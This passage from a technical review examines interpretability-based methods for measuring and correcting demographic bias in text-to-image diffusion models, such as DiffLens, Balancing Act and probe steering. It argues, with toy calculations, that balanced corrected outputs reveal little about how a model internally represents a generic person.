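| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

FairPro worked best, and the fixed instruction made both models slightly worse. The remaining scores are high but hard to convert into percentages. The study uses three gender categories, and if the score counts all three, a set of images split evenly between men and women would still score 0.5. Park and colleagues state that FairPro does not remove the biases encoded in the image generator itself.

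### "A person" or "a doctor"

These studies differ in how close they come to the generic person.

| Study | What it examined | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Prompt embeddings, cross-attention and final latents | Captions with "person" or "people"; professions |
| *Decoding Diffusion* | Hidden activations | Professions; "a person with" various hairstyles |
| *SCALEX*, test of defaults | Hidden activations | Professions |
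| Chakraborty and colleagues | Cross-attention | Professions |
| Kuchlous and colleagues | Prompt embeddings and pictures | Professions; "person" in a small model |
| Roos and colleagues | Pictures under different settings | "Lawyer" in Stable Diffusion |
| Park and colleagues | Prompt embeddings, decoded text and pictures | Occupations |

Wu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion neutral captions about a "person" that also describe a scene, such as a kitchen or a street with skateboards. The "person" captions in *Decoding Diffusion* also describe the person's hair. None of these studies traced the bare prompt "a person" through the embedding, the activations and the image. Occupation prompts are convenient because their stereotypes are strong and easy to detect, but the activations for "a pilot" combine what the model encodes about people with what it encodes about pilots. A gap between male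 and female pilots could come from either.

Most of the comparisons inside the model also cover gender but not race, even though white faces were a more consistent default than either gender in the audits of pictures.

Stable Diffusion's lean towards "man" does not necessarily carry over to newer systems such as Gemini, which generated mostly images of women in Balestri's audit. If Gemini's embedding of "a person" also lies closer to "a man", its denoiser, a prompt rewriter or a fairness correction must reverse that lean. Testing this would require access to the model's internals, which Google has not released.

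## Interventions that begin with the model's internal features

Comparing activations can show which group a neutral prompt is closest to, but not whether those activations cause what appears in the image. Researchers with access to a model's weights can test this by changing an activation while the model generates an image, keeping the prompt and noise the same, and seeing whether a different person appears.

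An intervention can change an activation without showing what it represents. Suppose that, along some direction in the denoiser's activations, pictures of men lie near −1 and pictures of women near +1. Adding 2 will turn most of the men into women whether the pictures for "a person" show 90% men or 50%, so we can't learn the original proportion from the effect of this change. We also can't learn anything from it about the features of the person that it leaves unchanged.

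### Steering a whole batch

In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) steered generation through the h-space, the activations at the denoiser's narrowest layer. They trained a linear classifier on these activations to predict attributes such as gender at every denoising step. With 2,000 training examples, it was more accurate than an ordinary image classifier trained on the same number, so apparent gender is easy to predict from this layer.

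During generation, the program averages the classifier's predictions over a batch of unfinished pictures to get the estimated proportions p̂. It then moves the activations towards the target p_ref:

h_new = h − γ × ∇L(p̂, p_ref)

L is a distance between the two distributions, ∇L is its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the push.

The method steers a batch as a whole, not each picture separately, because this mostly changes the faces that are easy to change. In an experiment on generated faces, Parihar and colleagues sorted women's faces by their distance from the classifier's dividing line between women and men, then tried to turn them all into men. The half nearest the line changed easily, while the half furthest from it came out distorted.

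A classifier trained on photographs of celebrities was ineffective for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Parihar and colleagues trained another on 10,000 labelled pictures generated from "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The table shows the gender discrepancy, which is the distance from an even split. A discrepancy of 0.317 corresponds to a split of roughly 72/28.

| Method | Faces, no occupation | Doctor | Firefighter |
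|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.355 | 0.235 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Same classifier, fixed group for each picture | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Balancing Act | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.093 |

Fair Diffusion did best for firefighters and worst when the prompt named no occupation. Steering the whole batch was barely better than assigning a group to each picture, except on celebrity faces, where it was clearly better (0.049 against 0.113).

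Parihar and colleagues also report success with three age groups and four racial groups, but this can't be confirmed from their table, because all its figures also appear in another of their tables under different methods and attributes. The figures also show the method doing worse than no intervention for age.

### How DiffLens selects and edits features

Balancing Act adjusts the bottleneck layer as a whole. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks the layer into parts and edits only a few of them. Its method, DiffLens, begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It does this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while an entry in the longer list, called a feature, more often responds to one.

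If h is the original list of activations and s the list of features, then

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec × s + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b so that the reconstruction ĥ stays close to h. For Stable Diffusion, s has 5,120 entries. On a model that generates only faces, Shi and colleagues got the most balanced results by keeping 32 features active.

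The next step is to find which features matter for, say, gender. Shi and colleagues train a linear classifier on the bottleneck activations, as Parihar and colleagues did, and score each feature by a method known as integrated gradients:

score(s_i) = (s_i − s_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂s_i dα

F is the probability that the classifier assigns to a group, and s′ is a baseline, such as all zeros. The integral averages the feature's effect on F as all the features move together from the baseline to their actual values. A gradient taken only at the actual values could be close to zero because F is already near 0 or 1.

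With a linear classifier and two groups, a feature's score within one picture is proportional to its activation above the baseline times how much each unit of activation raises the classifier's raw output. A feature with an activation 2 above the baseline and an effect of 0.6 per unit gets 1.2, four times the 0.3 of a feature with an activation 3 above the baseline and an effect of 0.1. The ranking therefore depends on the classifier as well as the diffusion model. For each attribute, Shi and colleagues add up the scores over 1,000 generated pictures and keep the top features, 30 in their main test on faces.

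To steer a picture, the program multiplies the selected features by a number β or adds β to them, then puts only the difference back into the denoiser:

h_new = h + W_dec × (s_new − s)

This keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the generated image. The program chooses a group at random and edits that group's features. In the reported experiments, Shi and colleagues edited features by multiplying their values. Because multiplying zero gives zero, the edits could only change features that were already active in the unfinished image.

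DiffLens trained its autoencoder for Stable Diffusion on 100,000 pictures whose prompts combined an occupation with a named group such as "male". It trained the classifier using prompts such as "a male old Indian person". The Stable Diffusion features therefore come from pictures of people whose group the prompt named, not from pictures prompted with just "a person".

### Results for DiffLens

Shi and colleagues first tested P2, the model that generates only faces and takes no prompt. The gender discrepancy fell from 0.226 to 0.002, or from a split of about 66/34 to a nearly even one. The age and race discrepancies fell by smaller proportions, from 0.592 to 0.401 and from 0.718 to 0.447, respectively.

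They generated 500 faces with Stable Diffusion for each of four occupations: doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist. They compared DiffLens with Balancing Act, with Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, and with Latent Editing and Latent Direction, two methods that add a learned vector for each group at the same layer. The last column gives the FID in the gender test; a lower FID is better.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
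|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166.1 |
| Balancing Act | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 151.7 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 |

DiffLens performed best on gender and age, but Latent Direction and fine-tuning did much better on race. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are still hard to identify precisely.

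The edits multiplied features by 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, by 3 for old people and by 5 for Black people. Settings that balance four occupations may not suit others, which may be why DiffLens generated too few men in Plitsis and colleagues' test.

Shi and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on P2. They edited either the original neurons or the sparse features, choosing them by attribution score or by how strongly they were active. They measured similarity by comparing each picture with its unedited version.

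| What they edited | Chosen by | Gender discrepancy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.226 | – |
| Neurons | Activation | 0.190 | 0.806 |
| Sparse features | Activation | 0.303 | 0.939 |
| Neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 0.860 |
| Sparse features | Attribution | 0.002 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement in balance comes from attribution, and most of the preserved detail comes from the sparse features. Editing the most active sparse features made the imbalance worse than it was in the unedited model, so the features that are most active in a typical face are evidently not the ones that determine its apparent gender.

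### What single features do

Shi and colleagues then altered the selected features one at a time to see how the faces changed. One feature shortened the hair and another added a moustache, and a classifier would count either change as evidence of a man, but no single feature represented "male". Other features turned the face to the side or lowered the head. The side pose appeared among the features for both gender and age, which Shi and colleagues attribute to how often it occurs in pictures of older men.

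The classifier's measure of "gender" combines hair, facial hair and conventions of photography. A method that uses these features to balance gender may therefore also change how people pose, which a count of men and women wouldn't reveal. However, Shi and colleagues show examples in which they adjust gender separately from side pose, short hair and smiling.

Shi and colleagues chose the labels by looking at a few edited faces, and another viewer might describe the same changes differently. They report an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 between the features' directions as evidence that the features are distinct. This shows that the directions differ, but a single direction can still carry several meanings. They also say that the features capture aspects of a concept such as gender and may not fully represent it.

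### A sparse autoencoder for the text encoder

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of network in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*. Their method, SAE Debias, applies it to the second-to-last layer of the CLIP text encoder, so it doesn't examine the denoiser. The method is "model-agnostic" in that it can be used with any generator that has a CLIP-type text encoder.

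The training data is 257,478 short biographies of real people in 28 occupations, with gender inferred from the pronouns. For each occupation, Wu, Wang and colleagues average the sparse features of the men's biographies and subtract the average for the women's. They then shift the embedding z of the occupation word in the user's prompt:

Δ = average for men − average for women

z_new = z + W_dec × (γ × Δ)

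where γ is a small negative number. For an occupation outside the 28, the program mixes the stored directions, giving more weight to those most similar to the new word.

The effect was slight. Wu, Wang and colleagues generated ten pictures of "a person" in each of 83 occupations and measured the average share of the majority gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, that share fell from 85.2% to 83.5%. With ten pictures per occupation, a generator with no gender preference would still average about 62%, so the reported fall is about 7% of the excess. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size between two independent sets of pictures, yet the paper's abstract calls the reduction substantial. In Stable Diffusion XL, the share fell by more than 6%, but the Inception Score also fell, from 13.8 to 10.3.

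The published formula may partly explain the modest results. With a negative γ, it moves every occupation away from the men's average and towards the women's, which should increase the imbalance in occupations such as nursing that the model already draws mostly as women. The results also fit those of Fair Mapping and FairImagen, which changed the prompt embedding much more than the pictures.

### Where the denoiser settles an unspecified gender

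In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that determine what the prompt leaves unspecified. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they started from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person". They generated about 3,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, recorded the activations after each attention layer, and labelled the finished pictures with a separate classifier. For every layer and denoising step, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from the activations.

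The denoiser has cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt, and self-attention layers, which let each location in the unfinished picture use information from other locations. Zaleska and colleagues found that probes for gender were generally more accurate after self-attention, especially near the middle of the network. Accuracy was low in the first denoising steps and rose later, so they began steering at step 15.

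They explain that "a person" doesn't specify gender, so the random noise determines the gender shown. One patch of noise may develop into long hair and another into lipstick, and self-attention makes the patches consistent with a single person.

To test this, they took each probe's direction w, scaled it to length one, and added a multiple of it to the activations:

H_new = H + α × w/‖w‖

They compared steering after self-attention with steering after cross-attention in the same blocks of the network, and also fine-tuned each kind of layer. The table shows how far the results were from equal shares.

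| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked better with self-attention for all three attributes. But a more accurate probe also gives a better steering direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer. With fine-tuning, self-attention did better only for gender, and for age it left the model slightly less balanced than before.

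Another limit is that these probes learn only what distinguishes pictures of men from pictures of women when the prompts are all neutral. If the word "person" itself makes the model more likely to generate men, that influence is present in every picture, and comparing the pictures won't reveal it. The probes can help explain why one noise sample becomes a man and another a woman, but not why more samples become one than the other, which is what researchers usually mean by a default.

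It is also uncertain how sharply the choice is localised. Zaleska and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Editing the best 20 of the 70 self-attention layers succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 91% for editing all 70 and 51% for editing 20 chosen at random. A random 20 would include five or six of the best layers on average, and some pictures may have shown Obama without any editing, but the result suggests that layers outside the best 20 have some influence.

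### A generic woman and "a woman"

Zaleska and colleagues' next experiment bears more directly on the generic human. They trained probes to distinguish the activations behind women generated for "a photo of a person" from those behind women generated for "a photo of a woman". The probes were right 70.5% of the time for women, 62.1% for men and 88.9% for younger people, compared with 50% for guessing.

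They conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for default choices and choices dictated by the prompt. The accuracies could have other explanations. The activations contain traces of the prompt, which a probe could detect even if the rest of the process were identical. The word "woman" may also produce more conventionally feminine pictures. On either explanation, a woman generated by default is represented differently inside the model from one the prompt specifies.

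That difference applies to DiffLens and Balancing Act, which learned their Stable Diffusion features from prompts that named the group, but its practical effect is small. When Zaleska and colleagues trained their steering probes on neutral prompts, the gender discrepancy was 0.089, compared with 0.087 for probes trained on explicit prompts. The neutral probes kept the pictures closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.883 compared with 0.850. A direction learned from prompts that specify men and women can thus control gender well when the prompt doesn't specify it, although it changes the picture somewhat more than necessary.

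### Newer models without a bottleneck

Models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 process the words and the picture together in one stack of layers. They have no narrow middle layer and no separate cross-attention, so DiffLens can't be transferred to them unchanged. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched these models with causal tracing. They ran two different prompts from the same noise, copied one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measured how much closer the first picture came to the second.

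A few layers had most of the effect. According to Chen and colleagues, the early ones set up the picture's structure, the middle ones take stereotyped concepts from the text, and the late ones spread those concepts across the picture. FairFlow steers only at these few layers, for part of the generation process.

Because the two prompts differ, copying activations gives causal evidence of where a change in the text takes effect. Zaleska and colleagues warn that this may not be where a model determines a detail that the text omits. The measure also compares whole pictures, so a layer that rearranges the background could score well without affecting anyone's gender.

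Zaleska and colleagues also tested their probes, which don't depend on a bottleneck, on FLUX. Steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, or the share of men from 39% to 95%. Such control is possible whether a model draws mostly women by default, as FLUX did here, or mostly men.

### What the edits add to a correlation

In Zeng and colleagues' study of professions, the activations were correlated with the proportions in the pictures, but something else, such as the prompt embedding, could have caused both. An edit that changes the person while keeping the prompt and the noise fixed rules out that explanation. The choice of features also matters. In DiffLens's comparison of selection methods, strengthening the most active features did not balance the pictures.

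The edits show that these activations can determine apparent gender, but not that they normally do. A strong enough edit might produce a man through a mechanism the model seldom uses. Holding the selected features at their average values and checking whether the default majority disappears would test their ordinary role more directly.

The search is also limited to attributes chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues looked for gender, age and race, so their search was not designed to find a feature that made everyone slim or able-bodied. On P2, FairFace both supplied the labels used to select the features and scored the results, so any cue it wrongly classifies as male could pass both stages.

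When the random choice is "white", both DiffLens and Zaleska and colleagues' method leave the model's activations unchanged, and the latter does the same for "adult", because Stable Diffusion already draws mostly white adults. The edits therefore move images away from a default person, who is whatever the model draws without intervention.

The size of the edits may hint at what the model's generic human looks like. Both teams used their largest setting for Black people. DiffLens used a factor of 5, compared with 1.5 for Asian and Indian people, and Zaleska and colleagues used a push of 15, compared with 10. This would make sense if Black people were furthest from what the model draws by default. But the researchers tuned these settings to get good pictures, and the edits for different groups act on different features or layers, so the numbers don't measure how far each group is from the default.

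Vardhana and colleagues looked for structure in the bottleneck layer without naming groups and found two clusters that didn't follow gender, even though a linear classifier can predict gender from that layer. So gender is apparently not the main way the model's generic faces differ.

Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, go further and search for features that nobody has named in advance. They train a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck activations and give each feature a score:

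minority score = d × (1 − ν)

The frequency ν is the share of pictures that activate the feature. The distinctiveness d is the distance, in CLIP's embedding space, between those pictures and the average picture. Both are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A feature with ν = 0.05 and d = 0.8 scores 0.76, while an equally distinctive feature with ν = 0.60 scores 0.32. People then look at the pictures that most strongly activate the highest-scoring features and describe what those pictures have in common. For "doctor", these features include a female doctor and a doctor in a suit.

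RAIGen does not use a fixed list of groups, though it still relies on CLIP to measure how distinctive a feature is. It finds features that the model can represent but seldom generates. The lowest-scoring features do not describe the default doctor, because, as Sreelatha and colleagues point out, a feature can also score low by being noisy or indistinct.

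## Does a corrected output tell us how the model represents a person?

Unlike RAIGen, most fairness methods for image generators don't search a model's internal features. Balestri criticizes this in one sentence of his literature review, writing that methods such as Fair Diffusion can shift the visible proportions but typically work post hoc and "do not interrogate models' internal representations of a generic human". He doesn't develop the point or test it in his experiments.

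Shi and colleagues make a similar criticism when they introduce DiffLens. They say that debiasing research has concentrated on guiding what a model generates and has often neglected the internal mechanisms that cause the bias. Unlike Balestri, they also claim that guidance and editing methods undermine those mechanisms, so that edits spill over into other parts of the picture. They don't cite Fair Diffusion for this claim. They list it with methods that modify the prompt, although it leaves the user's prompt unchanged. They do cite Balancing Act, which edits the same layer of the denoiser as DiffLens, so a method can work on the model's internals and still be open to their complaint about imprecise edits.

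Balestri's sentence combines several claims. Spelled out, an argument for it might run like this:

1. A post-hoc intervention leaves the model's representation of a person as it was.
2. The intervention works without anyone measuring that representation.
3. The corrected proportions depend on the target and the steering, and hardly at all on what the model would have drawn otherwise.
4. Even the uncorrected proportions are compatible with very different representations.

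If these are true, a balanced set of pictures is poor evidence of how the model represents a person.

### What stays the same when the weights do

With Fair Diffusion, the text encoder produces the same vectors for "a person" whether or not the program steers the picture. The steered and unsteered runs are identical during the 10 warm-up steps. After that, the noisy grids diverge, and so do the denoiser's activations. If steering produces a woman, for example, the activations differ from those that would have produced a man from the same noise.

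While it runs, the intervention changes the model's internal states, but not the rule by which the model turns a prompt and some noise into those states. Switching the guidance off restores the old proportions. If "representation" means that rule, then every post-hoc method leaves the representation unchanged by definition.

The claim that nobody measures the representation is true of Fair Diffusion's steering, which Friedrich and colleagues applied whatever the unguided picture showed, but false of several other post-hoc methods, including DiffLens. Fair Mapping starts by measuring distances between prompt embeddings, and SelfDebias and Debias Anything read the denoiser's activations. Balestri's "typically" allows for such exceptions, but they show that post-hoc methods can measure the representation. Fine-tuning can also leave it unmeasured, since Shen and colleagues' method needs only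 a classifier's labels for the finished pictures.

### How a correction hides the starting point

A toy calculation shows how little a corrected share depends on the original one. Suppose that a model draws women with probability p, that the target share is q, and that steering succeeds with probability s. When steering fails, the original draw stands. Then

corrected share of women = q × s + (1 − s) × p

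The earlier formula for Fair Diffusion can be applied here if we also assume that steering fails equally often in both directions. With a target of 50% and a success rate of 95%, a model that would have drawn 5% women without steering ends up at 0.475 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 47.75%. A model that would have drawn 60% women ends up at 0.475 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 50.5%. Both results fall within the 46% to 54% band that Friedrich and colleagues count as fair, even though the models differed by 55 percentage points before steering.

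No model can fail the test at this success rate, because the corrected share lies between 47.5% and 52.5% whatever p is. Nor can any model fail at a success rate of 92% or more, so passing shows only that the steering works.

Could someone work backwards from the corrected share? Rearranging the formula gives

p = (corrected share − q × s) / (1 − s)

With s at 95%, this divides by 0.05, which multiplies every error by 20. A share measured from 250 pictures has a margin of about six points either way, so the margin for p would be more than 120 points, wider than the range from 0% to 100%. Reducing that margin to ten points would take about 38,000 pictures. It would also require knowing s exactly, because a success rate of 90% and an original share of 27.5% also produce 47.75%.

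When steering is less effective, differences between models' defaults are easier to detect in the steered pictures. At a success rate of 60%, the same two models would end up at 32% and 54%, and a modest sample could be enough to tell them apart. Friedrich and colleagues didn't need to work backwards from steered pictures, because they also generated every picture without steering and learned about the model's defaults from those.

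Real success rates are uncertain. Brack and colleagues' judges found that gender edits to simple portraits almost always worked, but later tests on other prompts were less favourable. *LightFair* (2025) compared debiasing methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that some made the bias worse, including one labelled FairD, presumably Fair Diffusion. The toy model rules this out, since its formula can also be written as

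corrected share − q = (1 − s) × (p − q)

and the distance from the target can only shrink. If a correction increases the imbalance, then its failures must be lopsided, or the push must have effects that the formula omits. *LightFair* suggests that overcorrection may shift the bias from one attribute to another. In that case the corrected share reflects the quirks of the steering as well as the model, and it becomes an even worse guide to the original proportions.

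### Two models that both draw 84% men

A second toy example shows that removing the correction doesn't solve the problem. In it, a single internal number decides the apparent gender of each picture. The model draws a man when the number is above zero and a woman when it is below.

Two models both draw 84% men. In one, the numbers form a single bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In the other, they form two tight clusters, with 84% of pictures very close to +2 and 16% very close to −2.

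Yet the two models represent people differently. In the model with one cluster, gender is a matter of degree, and about a quarter of the pictures lie within half a unit of the dividing line. In the model with two clusters, no picture is near the line. Its pictures average 1.36, a value none of them has, so averaging its activations to find the "generic human" would produce a person the model never generates.

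The difference becomes visible if someone subtracts the same amount from every picture's number:

| Amount subtracted | Men, one spread-out cluster | Men, two tight clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0% |

A push of 1 balances one model perfectly and has no effect on the other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper on causal models, states more generally that two representations can be equivalent judging by their outputs alone and still respond differently to an intervention.

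Similarly, in real counts over Plitsis and colleagues' standard list of occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its fine-tuned version both looked balanced. Plitsis and colleagues attribute the original model's balance to strong stereotypes in opposite directions that cancel out, and the fine-tuned version's to real debiasing for prompts like those on the list. Counting each occupation separately would be enough to expose the difference.

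Even a finer count of groups leaves out which members of a group appear. Kuchlous and colleagues give an example with three possible pictures. A neutral prompt produces them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the same prompt with a group named produces them with probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Under their definition, the neutral prompt gives the group its full half of the pictures. Within that half, one picture is four times as common as the other, but the two are equally common when the prompt names the group. If the group is women, the neutral prompt produces an unrepresentative sample of the women the model draws when asked for women.

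### Identical pictures from different internals

Would seeing everything a model draws settle how it represents a person? *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies a case simple enough to check. Its networks are tiny compared with Stable Diffusion, and each one draws a single picture. A network receives a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every possible input.

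In the Picbreeder experiment, an open-ended search evolved a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the usual method. Because each hidden neuron's activity can be displayed as a picture, they could compare the two networks' internals directly. The evolved network came close to having a separate mechanism for each regularity in the picture. The trained network split single regularities into pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones, which Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. They suspect that large models have the same defect, but that remains a hypothesis. The two networks do show that identical outputs can come from very different internals.

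Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, worked out when outputs do constrain representations. They studied models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), compare it with a vector g(y) for each possible answer y, and assign probabilities by

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Many classifiers and language models have this form. A known theorem applies when two of them give exactly the same probability to every answer for every input, and their vectors don't all lie in a smaller subspace. An invertible linear transformation then turns one model's vectors into the other's. The theorem covers only these final vectors, so it doesn't contradict what Kumar and colleagues found among hidden neurons.

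Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. For any nonzero KL divergence, however small, some pairs of models differ by less than that amount but have vectors that no linear transformation can match. They construct such a pair by rearranging which groups of inputs lie next to each other and making the answer vectors very long. Each model then gives nearly all the probability to its top answer, so it hardly matters which answers are next to it. Classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, performed similarly but had substantially different representations, apparently for a comparable reason.

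They also define a stricter measure of distance between output distributions, and closeness by that measure does guarantee similar representations. In synthetic experiments, wider networks came closer to one another by this measure. These results don't cover diffusion models. But the share of men in the images for one prompt is a single number, which carries far less information than the probability of every answer to every input. If a near-perfect match on all those probabilities doesn't guarantee similar representations, matching the share of men can't be expected to either.

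Even an exact match determines the representation only up to a linear transformation, which can change whether "person" is closer to "man" or "woman". In an invented two-number embedding, "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (0, 1) and "person" is (0.6, 0.5). The cosine similarity of "person" is 0.77 to "man" and 0.64 to "woman". Doubling the second number in every embedding moves "person" to (0.6, 1.0). Its similarity is then 0.51 to "man" and 0.86 to "woman", so "person" is now closer to "woman".

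Stable Diffusion could undergo such a change and still produce the same picture for every prompt and noise sample. Its cross-attention layers begin by multiplying the prompt embedding by a matrix of weights, so halving the weights that apply to the second number exactly cancels the doubling. We therefore can't tell from the pictures whether "person" lies closer to "man" in the embedding.

Kuchlous and colleagues' theorem implies that if a model meets their conditions and produces a balanced set of pictures without steering, its neutral embedding can't be almost identical to one group's. We can't infer this from steered pictures, because fair guidance also uses the embeddings of "female person" and "male person", so the neutral embedding no longer determines the gender mix on its own.

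### Fair Diffusion's audit of CLIP

A defender of Fair Diffusion could object that Friedrich and colleagues looked inside the model when they audited CLIP. Balestri's sentence is unfair to the paper if it implies that they examined only the output.

The CLIP test covered only the image network and mostly concerned occupational themes. The part closest to people in general used pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and CLIP associated African American faces more with the unpleasant ones, though the test had only six photographs per group. The audit did not measure how the text encoder or the denoiser handles "a person", and the steering uses none of the audit's results. Friedrich and colleagues list separating the components to find the sources of bias as future work.

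### Steering as a probe

Another reply is that steering is itself a way to examine the model. If a model can't be steered towards a group, it has presumably not learned to represent that group. Friedrich and colleagues reasoned this way about the words "gender" and "non-binary person".

A successful intervention does prove that the model can draw the group, which counting its default outputs might never reveal. A failure is harder to interpret, because weak settings, conflicting instructions or classifier errors could produce the same result. Knowing what a model can draw also doesn't tell us what it draws when the prompt doesn't specify a group. For example, both toy models with 84% men can draw women.

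Steering would be a better probe if researchers varied its strength and recorded the response, because the toy models in the table differ in that response. Shi and colleagues varied the strength of DiffLens's edits on the face generator P2 until the pictures ranged from almost all men to almost all women. They used the results to compare picture quality between methods, but the same results could show whether a model's faces change gradually or flip as the strength increases. A corrected share at one fixed setting can't show this, because it records the response at only one strength. Even the full set of results would describe only the direction that someone chose to push in.

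### Balestri's own evidence

Balestri is open to his own criticism, since he draws conclusions about internal representations from the pictures of two black-box services.

The toy formula shows how much a hidden correction could change a model's output. Gemini drew women in 93.7% of Balestri's pictures. An uncorrected model that favours women that strongly would produce this figure. A model that normally draws women only 30% of the time would also produce it if a hidden instruction told it to always draw a woman and worked 91% of the time: 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.30 = 0.937. The second model is hypothetical, but Balestri suspects that Google intervened.

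This means that Balestri's study can't supply the examination he finds missing, and that his sentence applies to any inference from a model's pictures to its internals, whether or not someone has corrected the pictures. The criticism of Fair Diffusion could still be true.

### Why look inside if people only see pictures?

People who use an image generator never see its embeddings. One objection is that if the pictures are fair, the representation behind them has no practical importance.

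If the pictures were fair for every prompt, setting and user, it is hard to see what complaint about them would remain, but nobody can test every case. Plitsis and colleagues' search shows how much a standard list of prompts can miss, even beyond occupations. For prompts about a person doing some activity, a language model's ordinary suggestions produced 35% men and 35% women, with the rest counted as neither. Prompts from their search for male-leaning wording didn't mention gender, yet produced 73% men and 7% women. Words such as "screens", "saxophone" and "thoughtful" were associated with men, and "library", "garden" and "cozy" with women.

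That search relied on measurements of the denoiser's activations. On the unmodified model, it found prompts that produced 66% women, while prompts from a language model told to hint at women produced only 46%. The measurements therefore helped to find skewed outputs that guessing had missed. On the fine-tuned model, however, the two approaches reached 42% and 41%. A classifier of finished pictures could probably have guided the same search, but more slowly.

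Representations can also affect people when they are used to evaluate image generators. Developers often use CLIP to score how well a picture matches its prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues found that biased embeddings can lead to lower scores for generators whose pictures are balanced. Someone who chose between generators by that score could reject the fairer one, and correcting its pictures would not remove the bias from the score.

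These practical reasons depend on whether internal measurements predict something about the pictures, and the evidence for that is mixed. Fair Mapping nearly equalised the embedding distances but left most of the skew in the pictures. Activations deeper in the denoiser tracked the proportions much better.

### There may be no generic human to find

Balestri's phrase "a generic human" implies that the model has one. GPT Image 1.5 produces opposite majorities for "a human being" and "someone", which is hard to reconcile with a single generic human. The toy model with two clusters also has no typical person at its centre.

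Under Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis, a large model's knowledge of people may be fractured, with separate mechanisms for "a person", "someone" and "a doctor" where one would have been enough. It may also be entangled, so that changing one of these mechanisms may disturb things that have nothing to do with people. In their example, a single set of neurons changes both hair colour and the foliage in the background. If the model's knowledge is fractured in this way, it may have several slightly different versions of a generic human instead of one.

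There is some evidence against complete fracture, since the clusters that Vardhana and colleagues found for "a person" also worked for librarians and doctors.

The criticism doesn't depend on the model having a single generic human, though. We can instead ask, for each phrase, what in the model decides gender, age or race when the prompt leaves them out, and whether the mechanism is the same for different phrases. Fair Diffusion's corrected pictures don't answer those questions either. But this version of the criticism has to give up the idea that an audit could find one default person in the model and describe them.

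### Unexamined, unchanged or harmful

The claim that "Fair Diffusion leaves the model's generic human alone" can mean that nobody has examined the representation, that the method has not changed it, or that the representation still does harm. Each of these can be true without the others, and a comparison of four methods shows this for the first two.

| Method | What researchers measured inside the model | Did the weights change? |
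|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | Associations in CLIP's image network | No |
| DiffLens | Denoiser features for gender, age and race | No |
| Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning | Nothing | Yes |
| Zaleska and colleagues' fine-tuning | Denoiser activations for neutral prompts | Yes |

For a frozen model, the generic human remains unexamined until researchers measure the embeddings and activations for "a person" with the correction switched off. Measurements of named groups or of doctors are not quite enough, so DiffLens also leaves the generic person in Stable Diffusion largely unexamined, even though it studies the model's internals in detail. For a fine-tuned model, researchers need to take the measurement both before and after training.

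Freezing a model leaves its representation of a person unchanged by construction, because the weights stay the same. Whether fine-tuning changes that representation is an open question that counting pictures cannot settle. Plitsis and colleagues tested a version of Shen and colleagues' model with a fine-tuned text encoder and the same denoiser, so the denoiser received new embeddings. The pictures were still skewed for the prompts their search found, which suggests that training had changed how the model handles prompts like those in its training list and had done less elsewhere. But if the denoiser itself introduces the skew, as Fair Mapping's results suggest, pictures can be skewed even when the embedding has changed thoroughly.

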